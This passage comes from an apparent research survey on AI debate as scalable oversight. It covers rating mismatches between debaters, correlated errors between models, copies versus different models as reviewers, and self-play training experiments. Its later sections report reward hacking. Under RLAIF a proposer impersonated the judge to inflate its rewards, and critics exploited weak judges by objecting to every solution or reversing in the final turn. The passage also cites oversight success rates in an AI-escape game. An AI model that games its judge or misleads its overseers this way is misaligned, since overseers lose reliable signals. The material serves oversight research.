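The tournament used 291 questions, and the self-play debates used a separate set of 400. When debaters argued against copies of themselves, the judge was more accurate if the debater had a higher tournament rating. Higher-rated debaters also gained more from having the correct answer. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Consultancy amounts to an extreme mismatch, because the consultant has no opponent. This suggests that extra persuasiveness helps the judge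 when both sides have it and harms the judge when only one does. The evidence is indirect, because the study did not gradually weaken one debater while keeping the other fixed.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the link between ratings and accuracy held for other tasks. They used five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose the best of four attempts. They sampled 512 pairings, an equal number from each set of questions. Each debater made one argument without seeing the other's, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged the debates.

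All five debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. On questions about a text that the judge could not see, higher-rated debaters also made the judge more accurate. On mathematics, logic and general-knowledge questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less. Kenton and colleagues concluded that stronger debaters helped, but only modestly.

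Failures also had different causes in the two studies. When human judges chose the wrong answer in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the most common reason was that the debater defending the correct answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. A stronger honest debater might have prevented these mistakes. Kenton and colleagues read 12 failed debates about logic puzzles and traced 11 of the failures to the judge's faulty reasoning. In many failed debates, the losing side had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument but the judge did not use that information, so a stronger honest debater would probably have helped little.

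### What a rating gap would cost

Neither study gives a simple figure for what a mismatch costs, but the Elo formula allows an estimate. Suppose the correct answer is worth about 200 points, which is what the 76% accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment implies on their scale. If one debater is then *g* points stronger than the other, whichever side it takes, the debater with the correct answer wins with probability

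$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(200 \pm g)/400}}$$

where the sign is plus if the stronger debater has the correct answer and minus if the weaker one does.

| Rating gap | Correct answer wins if the stronger debater has it | Correct answer wins if the weaker debater has it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 100 | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| 200 | 91% | 50% | 70% |
| 400 | 97% | 24% | 60% |

A small mismatch reduces the judge's accuracy only slightly if the researchers assign the answers at random, because the stronger debater is honest half the time. In training, however, the stronger debater may be able to choose its answer. If a false answer is easier to produce, the column where the honest debater is weaker is more relevant, and there a lead of 200 points is enough to lower the judge's accuracy to chance.

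These figures are estimates that assume the correct answer is worth 200 points to every debater, although Khan and colleagues found that it was worth more to stronger debaters. The results also depend on the rating scale. Kenton and colleagues divided rating differences by 500, while Khan and colleagues divided them by 400, so a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 86% on the first scale and 91% on the second.

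### The gap between the debaters and the judge

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap in strength between an overseer and the system it oversees. In its version of debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the systems it oversees. Two debaters can be equally strong and both be far stronger than their judge, so the results do not show what happens when one debater is stronger than the other.

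Engels and colleagues gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent of oversight, using the same 400-point scale as Khan and colleagues. On this scale, an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent would succeed in about 9% of games. These ratings measure skill at a particular game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used a separate rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. An increase in general ability may improve a model's play a great deal, a little or not at all.

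In debates about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters were about the same as those of less capable models. Engels and colleagues expected the debater ratings to change little because debaters argue against each other, so when both improve, the refutations improve along with the lies. The result is little evidence of what happens when only the liar improves.

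Engels and colleagues also estimated how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and the chain succeeds only if every link does. For a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the last model, with the best number of links, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
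|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Finding deliberate backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate did much better than the other games, but the comparison overstates its advantage. Engels and colleagues modelled their debates on those of Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge chose between two answers, so a judge that guessed would have a 50% chance of success in a single debate.

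### Making different models equally strong

Developers who want to match two models first need to measure how strong each one is. They can use tournament ratings, but these also reflect the judge's preferences. If a Gemini judge favours Gemini debaters, as Kenton and colleagues suspected, a debater from another family with an equal rating may be the better one. They also found that Gemma 7B, another Google model, did relatively better when the older Gemini Pro 1.0 was the judge. Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign that judges ranked debaters built on their own model more highly, although changing the judge did alter the final ranking. Ratings can also average out differences between subjects, so two models with the same rating may be badly mismatched if one is better at law and the other at programming.

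Best-of-*N* sampling can help the weaker model by giving it more attempts. Khan and colleagues found that this raised debaters' ratings, but GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving after 16 attempts. The choice of model still had the largest effect on persuasiveness, so extra attempts may close a small gap but not a large one. GPT-4-Turbo also selected the arguments for every debater, so a weaker model using this method relied partly on a stronger model's judgement.

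A debater can also revise its draft using another model's criticism. This helped, but less than choosing the best of several attempts. Khan and colleagues also fine-tuned the weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to debate. It improved but still did not surpass Claude 2.0.

A higher-rated debater does not always make the judge more accurate. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, choosing the best of four attempts raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Both studies used extra attempts to create debaters of different strengths, not to make different models equally strong.

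Developers could also give the weaker debater a higher word limit, but this might equalise the two models' ratings without making the weaker one any better at finding a race condition. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, rated the longer ones higher. They considered this a bias, because judges also preferred longer arguments that were worse, and set strict word limits to control it.

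Swapping sides is the best tested of these methods, although researchers have mainly used it to make comparisons fair, as Khan and colleagues did in their tournament. Swapping does not make either debate more even. At a gap of 400 points, the correct answer still has a 97% chance of winning one debate and a 24% chance of winning the other, by the estimates above.

But the two results together can reveal a mismatch. If the same debater wins from both sides, it is probably winning through skill, and the judge should not trust either verdict. If the same answer wins twice, that is better evidence. Suppose the judge accepts only answers that win both debates, and that the two results are independent. The Elo formula then gives these figures:

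| Rating gap | Questions on which one answer wins twice | Accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 91% |
| 200 | 50% | 91% |
| 400 | 26% | 91% |

Under these assumptions, the mismatch leaves more questions undecided but does not make the accepted answers less accurate, because the stronger debater's advantage helps the correct answer in one debate and harms it equally in the other. Real results would probably be worse. The two debates concern the same question, so a judge that misunderstands it may make the same mistake in both. The method also fails against a lie that the weaker debater cannot refute and that persuades the judge even when the stronger debater argues against it.

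A handicap would instead add points to the weaker debater's score, much as Irving and colleagues suggested compensating a debater for its place in the speaking order. If one model has a 100-point lead, developers could require it to win by a margin that corresponds to 100 points. Neither of the 2024 studies tried this with different models. A handicap could make the two models win equally often, but it would penalise the stronger model whether it was right or wrong. And if the weaker model has failed to notice that two withdrawals can overdraw the account, the judge will not learn about the bug from the extra points.

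## Whether similar models miss the same errors

A critic that is good on average is no help if it overlooks the same bugs as the author. Young expects copies of a model to do so because they share all their knowledge. Other researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, and some have compared copies and different models as reviewers.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Counting how often two models agree on the same test is the simplest way to compare them, but accurate models agree mostly because both are right. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of them.

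Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far two models' agreement exceeds what their accuracy would produce by chance. They call the measure CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. In its simplest version, each model picks one of *n* options. If the models have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on this share of questions:

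$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)}{n - 1}$$

The first term covers questions that both get right. The second covers questions that both get wrong by happening to choose the same wrong option. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which they actually agree, then

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree. The table applies the formula to invented results for two pairs of models on 900 questions with four options each.

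| | Both models 90% accurate | Both models 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 729 | 540 |
| Only one right | 162 | 180 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3 | 135 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 81.3% | 75.0% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 81.3% | 52.0% |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.48 |

The more accurate models agree with each other more often than the less accurate ones do, even though their mistakes are unrelated. The less accurate models usually fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong answer.

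The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and the other gives them 51% and 49%, their first choices differ although their probabilities are almost the same. An older measure, error consistency, counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if the answers differ. Whether they differ matters in a debate, because two agents that are both wrong have something to argue about only if their answers are different.

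Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use a simpler measure. They take only the questions that both models got wrong and calculate how often the two chose the same wrong answer. With four options, random guessing among the wrong answers would give one third. Here are two more invented pairs, in which every model is 70% accurate:

| | First pair | Second pair |
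|---|---|---|
| Both right | 540 | 420 |
| Only one right | 180 | 420 |
| Both wrong | 180 | 60 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 135 | 45 |
| Agreement when both err | 75% | 75% |
| CAPA | 0.48 | −0.01 |

The pairs are equally similar by Kim and colleagues' measure, but the first pair gives the same wrong answer three times as often. Anyone choosing a critic also needs to know how often the critic and the author are wrong on the same question.

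### Similar judges and similar teachers

To test whether judges favour models like themselves, Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

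Goel and colleagues found that judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, because good judges resemble good models and good models deserve high marks. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. This could happen even if the judges didn't recognise or prefer a familiar style, because a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one will accept it from any model.

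Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they had one model judge others, using its own answers as the answer key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own developer, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, which lost marks whenever they were right and the judge was wrong. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites a later audit by Kuai and colleagues in which judges with stronger statistical ties to a model were more likely to wrongly endorse its output.

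Differences between models can also help in training. In *weak-to-strong* training, a strong model learns from labels written by a weaker one and can end up outperforming it. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The strong models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, started at 75.1% accuracy on average. Their weaker teachers, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, had already trained on the task and reached 79.2%. After training on the teachers' labels, the strong models reached 82.5%.

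The strong student models improved more on tasks where they and their teachers had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after Goel and colleagues allowed for the gap in accuracy between the two models, so much of the apparent benefit of difference came from that gap. Training the strong models on correct labels instead brought them to 86.3% accuracy. A student that also kept everything its teacher alone got right could have reached 89.2%.

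These results concern judges and teachers. Goel and colleagues did not test debate. They also had no way to make a model less similar without changing its ability, so they could not show that similarity caused the effects.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it.

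Kim and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. Across 349 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected from random guessing. Across 71 models on another leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

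On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture by 7.6, after allowing for other differences between the models. On the second, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, they would agree on about 74%. Using a critic from another company may therefore help less than a developer would hope, especially if both models are very accurate.

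Faulty answer keys could account for part of the trend. If 3% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that scores 90% and answers those questions correctly will have almost a third of its apparent errors on them, as will any other model that does equally well. For a model that scores 60%, the same questions make up less than a tenth of its apparent errors. Two highly accurate models could therefore seem to share many mistakes on questions that both answered correctly.

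Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Measurements from 2026 mostly confirm that different models share errors, but they give a less clear answer about whether the problem grows with ability:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since an unlikely event that happens makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.
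- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Removing questions with suspect answer keys made little difference. High correlation is therefore not confined to the most capable models.
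- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) points the other way. The two best models deviated from the expected responses in nearly unrelated ways, with a correlation of 0.12, whereas the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. But this is a single pair of good models on 62 tasks, and the paper measured deviations in responses, which are not the same thing as wrong answers on a test.

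Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a compression program. Compressing two texts together saves more space than compressing them separately if the texts follow similar patterns. They then removed the difference that remained after shuffling each text, leaving only differences in the order of the characters.

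Models that wrote more differently by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Shared failure was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. The association was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22. Differences in the meaning of the responses did not predict shared failure, which suggests that two models can differ in what they say and still fail on the same questions. Unlike CAPA, Tieman and Markou's analysis also accounts for wrong options that attract nearly every model. Because they held ability constant, their result does not show whether better models err more alike.

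### A copy or a different model as reviewer

The most extensive comparison, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), used 37 models and nine sets of problems. Models checked their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. The paper measured the benefit of checking as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right.

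Checking by a model from a different family helped most, and self-checking helped least. Reviewers were more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Models with strong reasoning training gained almost nothing from self-checking, perhaps because they already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in 1% to 2% of answers from older families.

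Some of the advantage of checking across families may come from how Lu and colleagues averaged their results. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a reviewer accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, 77% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points. If the model answers 90% correctly, 95% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of only 5 points. A strong model that checks itself is always checking a strong model's answers, whereas its results across families include answers from many weaker models, which have more mistakes to catch. The strong model's remaining mistakes are also likely to be on harder questions. A fair comparison would have a copy of the answering model and a different model check the same answers.

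Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared how well different models reviewed 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, ten each of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors. The reviewers were a fresh copy of Opus, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. With the same prompt, the copy's average F1 score was 28.6% and GPT-5.4's was 32.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The weaker Gemini model scored 24.0% even though it also saw the original request.

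In the first round of reviews, the copy and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors:

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy found it | 35 | 21 |
| Copy missed it | 29 | 65 |

The mixed pair found 85 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by copies found 64 (42.7%). But GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, and the other two rounds of reviews by copies found 37 and 29. The mixed pair may have done better simply because its second reviewer found more errors. When Song compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, the mixed pair's lead was about four percentage points and no longer statistically significant.

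The results also varied with the type of work. With the same prompt, the copy scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% versus 29.8%) but lower on tutorials (24.5% versus 40.7%). A different model's knowledge can also cause false alarms. By a rough keyword classification, 136 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false positives were claims that some feature or tool did not exist.

Song's evidence is weak. The study is a preprint by a single author, the original output of the copies no longer exists, and an automatic program decided which errors each reviewer had found. That program compared the reviews with notes in Korean, which may have lowered the copy's score, because 20 of its 30 first-round reviews were in English. The errors were also planted, rather than mistakes Opus had made while trying to do the work well, so a copy had no particular reason to overlook them.

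Smaller comparisons show little or no advantage for a different reviewer. In *ACT as Human* (2025), GPT-4o answered questions about medical images and then looked for its own mistakes. It found 160, and five other models found between 149 and 170. In one case in *Gym-Anything* (2026), a copy of the original model and a different model both found the main fault in a set of software tasks, but the different model also found three lesser faults, including a file in the wrong folder.

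### Ability against difference

A critic that makes different mistakes from the author may also make more of them. Suppose the bank's author model overlooks 20% of the flaws in its code, and that a critic then reviews the same code. If the two overlook flaws at rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, with correlation *r*, the share that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1 - m_1)\,m_2(1 - m_2)}$$

The first part is what both would miss by chance, and the second is what the correlation adds. All the figures in this table are illustrative:

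| Critic | Misses alone | Correlation with author | Missed by chance | Added by correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 20% | 0.6 | 4.0% | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| Different model | 35% | 0.1 | 7.0% | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Weaker different model | 60% | 0.1 | 12.0% | 2.0% | 14.0% |

The different model that misses 35% of flaws is clearly a worse reviewer than the copy, but it leaves fewer flaws undetected. The one that misses 60% is too weak for its independence to compensate. With these correlations, the different model and the copy leave the same number of flaws undetected when the different model misses about 58%.

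The result depends heavily on the correlation of 0.1, which may be optimistic. Song's counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between the errors that the copy and GPT-5.4 missed. With that correlation, the different model that misses 35% would leave 12.9% of flaws undetected, hardly better than the copy. At correlations above about 0.35, it would do worse than the copy. The copy's correlation of 0.6 is also a guess, and the comparison would change just as much if that figure were lower.

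The formula leaves out false alarms. A critic could miss nothing by objecting to every function, but the bank would then depend entirely on the judge to dismiss the bad objections. On code, GPT-5.4 found 40.0% of Song's planted errors, slightly more than the 36.7% the copy found when it could see the original request. However, 35.6% of GPT-5.4's objections matched a planted error, compared with 46.9% of the copy's.

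### Answering and criticising are different tasks

Defenders of self-play can object that most of these correlations compare one model's answers with another's. In a debate, the second copy's task is to find a fault in the first copy's answer, and training can reward it for doing so. Two copies asked to write a withdrawal function may both forget that requests can arrive at the same time, but either might think of a sequence of requests that would overdraw the account if asked for one. The correlation between the first copy's mistakes and the second copy's oversights could therefore be lower than the correlation between their answers. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the copy in the table would reduce undetected flaws to 8.8%, about the same as the better of the two different models.

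There is some evidence that a copy of a model can see errors the original overlooks. Elasky and colleagues' critics often rejected wrong answers from their own copies, even without training as critics, and the blind spot for planted errors in *Self-Correction Bench* also suggests this. But models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes they had really made when these were presented as somebody else's. The models were not asked to look for faults or rewarded for finding any, so a critic in a debate might do better. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot for the planted errors, so they have less to gain from seeing their work presented as somebody else's.

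Switching from writing answers to looking for faults would also help a critic that is a different model. The switch favours copies only if it reduces their correlation with the author by more than it reduces a different model's. Lu and colleagues' reviewers were already judging answers instead of writing them, and they still tended to accept wrong solutions that resembled their own. A reward for finding faults also cannot supply knowledge the critic lacks, such as the bankers' rule for calculating interest.

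None of these comparisons isolates the effect of shared weights. To isolate it, researchers could first find a copy of the author model and a different model that are equally good at criticising a third model's work. They would then ask both critics to find mistakes the author model made itself, rather than planted ones, with the same instructions and the same reward for finding them.

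## What self-play does in training

A reward for finding faults might teach a model to notice errors that it would have made itself. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) had a small Llama 3 model debate copies of itself about stories that the judge could not read, and trained it to prefer speeches that raised the judge's confidence in its side. They reported that this training made the judge about four percentage points more accurate. When they trained a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent, the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend.

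The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the stories than it had before training, while the consultant quoted about 70% fewer. Rebuttals seem to have mattered less, since the judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read arguments for both answers by consultants who never saw each other's speeches.

The experimenters assigned each debater an answer to defend, so training could improve the arguments but not the answers. A developer who trains a model by debate also wants it to get more answers right.

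### One model as proposer and critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment that measured this. They trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class in two roles: as proposer, it solved competition-style mathematics problems, and as critic, it attacked solutions. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not change during training. By itself, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out validation problems. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

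For each problem, the program chose at random whether to train the solution or the critique, so each role got about half of the training. To train the solution, the model wrote several solutions and a critique of each. To train the critique, it wrote one solution and several critiques of it. The judge's eight votes decided both rewards, *r* for the proposer and 1 − *r* for the critic. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure progress, not to set the rewards.

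They compared debate with RLAIF under the same judge, and with training on the true answers, which served as an approximate ceiling.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique (debate) | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between RLAIF and the true answers, or about 45%. As training continued, accuracy declined under RLAIF but stayed near its peak under debate. This difference matters more in practice than the size of the gain, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and would struggle to use a method that gets worse soon afterwards.

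Kenton and colleagues explain in a blog post that they would keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so users of the finished model would never see the debate. They include the critic to make the reward more accurate, and accept that it may lie as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers.

### How a judge gets worse while rewards rise

To detect judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC, between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 if the judge is always right, 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if it is always wrong. Let *a* be the number of right answers that the judge accepts and *b* the number that it rejects. Let *c* be the number of wrong answers that it accepts and *d* the number that it rejects. Then

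$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The table applies the formula to invented results for 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 630 | 70 | 90 | 210 | 0.61 |
| After the proposer hacks the judge | 680 | 20 | 240 | 60 | 0.29 |
| After the critic hacks the judge | 100 | 600 | 20 | 280 | 0.11 |

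When the proposer hacks the judge, the proposer's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.92, but its answers are no better. When the critic hacks the judge, the proposer's average reward falls to 0.12. The MCC drops in both cases, so it can be used to detect hacking by either side.

In the real experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily under RLAIF while the reward rose. The proposer had learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or as an opponent. It did this in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all cases by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became more superficial.

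Under debate, the MCC remained stable much longer, and the proposer did not develop these habits, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. Sometimes it correctly pointed out steps the proposer had skipped. At other times it quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles occasionally won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

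The reward shaped this behaviour more than the instructions did. Kenton and colleagues told one critic to confirm correct solutions and another to attack, but both ended up arguing in the same way. In another test, they told the proposer to give wrong answers. It complied at first, and once revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then brought it to about the same peak accuracy as before. They call this a relatively mild test, because a model might unlearn an instruction more easily than a harmful goal acquired in earlier training.

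### Less pressure on the proposer

For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, to a quarter of its usual value. Training both roles at once was less stable at the full rate. Only half of each batch trained the solutions, so the proposer changed more slowly than it did under RLAIF. Slower training would delay judge hacking even if the critic were useless.

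The study describes no RLAIF run with the lower learning rate, so it is hard to say how much of the stability came from the critic. Slower training is a less obvious explanation for debate's higher peak, although a lower learning rate can sometimes raise the peak too. The absence of impersonation late in training is better evidence that the critic made a difference, since it suggests that the proposer had learned something different and was not just learning more slowly.

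The peak figures are also uncertain. Kenton and colleagues pooled three RLAIF runs and four debate runs, and estimated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent evidence. The ceiling came from a single run. Debate closed 45% of the gap, but it would have closed 37% if that run had peaked one point higher, or 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

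### Equal weights in an unequal game

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of critiques. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour long arguments. The proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs.

The main experiments limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward if it went over. All three limits led to similar accuracy. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy held steady. The limits applied only to text the judge could see, so the critic could still reason privately at any length.

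The collapse weakens an argument for self-play from Irving and colleagues, who wanted two copies of a model because they would be equally strong. Here both roles had the same weights, but the critic could read the solution and tailor its attack, while the proposer had to write a solution that would survive any attack. The word limit reduced the critic's advantage, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain to a weak judge.

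The critic may also be better at classifying solutions than at leading the judge to the right verdict. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train only the critic, with a fixed proposer. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its verdict too rarely.

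### An extra round for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Under RLAIF, the proposer hacked the weakened judge sooner. Adding a critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting the proposer answer the critique slowed it further. With both additions, training with the weakened judge produced a proposer nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and only a critique.

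The extra round did not help the normal judge because its performance was already stable. This fits Elasky and colleagues' tests without training, where a critic helped most when it was much better than the judge at classifying answers.

The arguments were often bad. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer replied in capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. Still, the judge paid more attention to mathematical details after a rebuttal, and the first solutions improved. Kenton and colleagues call the improvement a tentative sign in favour of longer debates, but say they had hoped for better behaviour in the later turns.

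### Critics that object to everything

A smaller experiment, posted on a forum in 2026, also used one model in both roles and a weaker judge, but its critics exploited flaws in the judge. Copies of Qwen3-30B debated the harder problems in MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and Llama 3.1 8B judged the debates. In the longer version, the critic attacked the solution, the proposer replied, and the critic spoke again.

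The critic learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate. In the longer debates, it learned to agree with the solution at first and then declare it wrong in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps, the judge was rejecting many correct solutions. A stronger judge, another copy of Qwen3-30B, made the same kind of mistake, but the problem developed more slowly.

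The proposer's accuracy rose anyway, and with the weaker judge it ended higher than it did in training without a critic. This is possible because training compared the rewards of eight attempts at the same problem. In the invented table above, the judge misled by the critic accepts 14% of right answers and 7% of wrong ones. Right answers still receive twice the reward on average, so training still favors solving the problem.

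Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the experiments to the difficulty of the tasks. In the forum experiment, Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise most mistakes. Each turn was limited to 768 tokens, which restricted how long the model could reason, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that this limit was meant to leave room for improvement. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the model still had to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions.

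Length is probably another reason. A turn of 768 tokens is several times longer than the 150 words that Kenton and colleagues allowed, and their critics hacked the judge when they had no limit. Both experiments therefore suggest that a critic tends to exploit a weak judge unless something restrains it. They differ in the effect on the proposer, whose accuracy collapsed in one and rose in the other. The forum result comes from a single random seed, and more work had gone into the prompts for debate than into those for the baseline.

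### Whether the critic needs training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found that an untrained critic may be enough. The group used best-of-*N* selection to imitate the effect of training without changing any weights. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal mathematics and visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model then estimated how likely each solution was to be correct, given each critique.

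Optimising the proposer means drawing *n* solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one with the highest score. If a solution ranks *k*th from the bottom out of 50, the chance of selecting it is

$$\left(\frac{k}{50}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{50}\right)^n$$

The top-ranked solution has a 2% chance when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. To optimise the critic, the researchers instead favour the critiques that lower a solution's score most. They can therefore strengthen one side without changing the other, which is difficult when both share their weights.

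A stronger critic should help when only a few critiques expose a fault. Suppose a judge gives two programs these scores after three different critiques:

| | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound program | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Faulty program | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 |

With an average critic, the faulty program comes out ahead. With the harshest of the three critiques for each program, the sound one wins.

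Optimising the proposer directly against the judge led it to choose worse solutions on the programming and formal mathematics questions. Adding a critic largely corrected this, but optimising the critic made almost no further difference to accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but made results worse in formal mathematics, and optimising the rebuttal made no clear difference. Arcadia Alignment calls its findings on the critic inconclusive because its method could not detect small gains.

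According to a follow-up comment, an untrained critic may have done so well because averaging the judge's score over many critiques of one solution removed much of the noise, which had a large effect. Choosing the harshest critique had little effect, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. More critiques may therefore be useful even without training the critic to write better ones.

Selecting for harshness also does not guarantee a correct argument. In one programming problem, the program must calculate the average number of steps a random walker takes to visit every point in a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, a faulty program's formula gave 6. A weak critique wrongly confirmed this number, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave 4 as the correct answer, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct answer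 is actually 5 (one step to the first neighbour, one step back and an average of three more to reach the second), so the stronger critique led the judge to the right verdict with a wrong calculation.

### Why a fixed critic failed elsewhere

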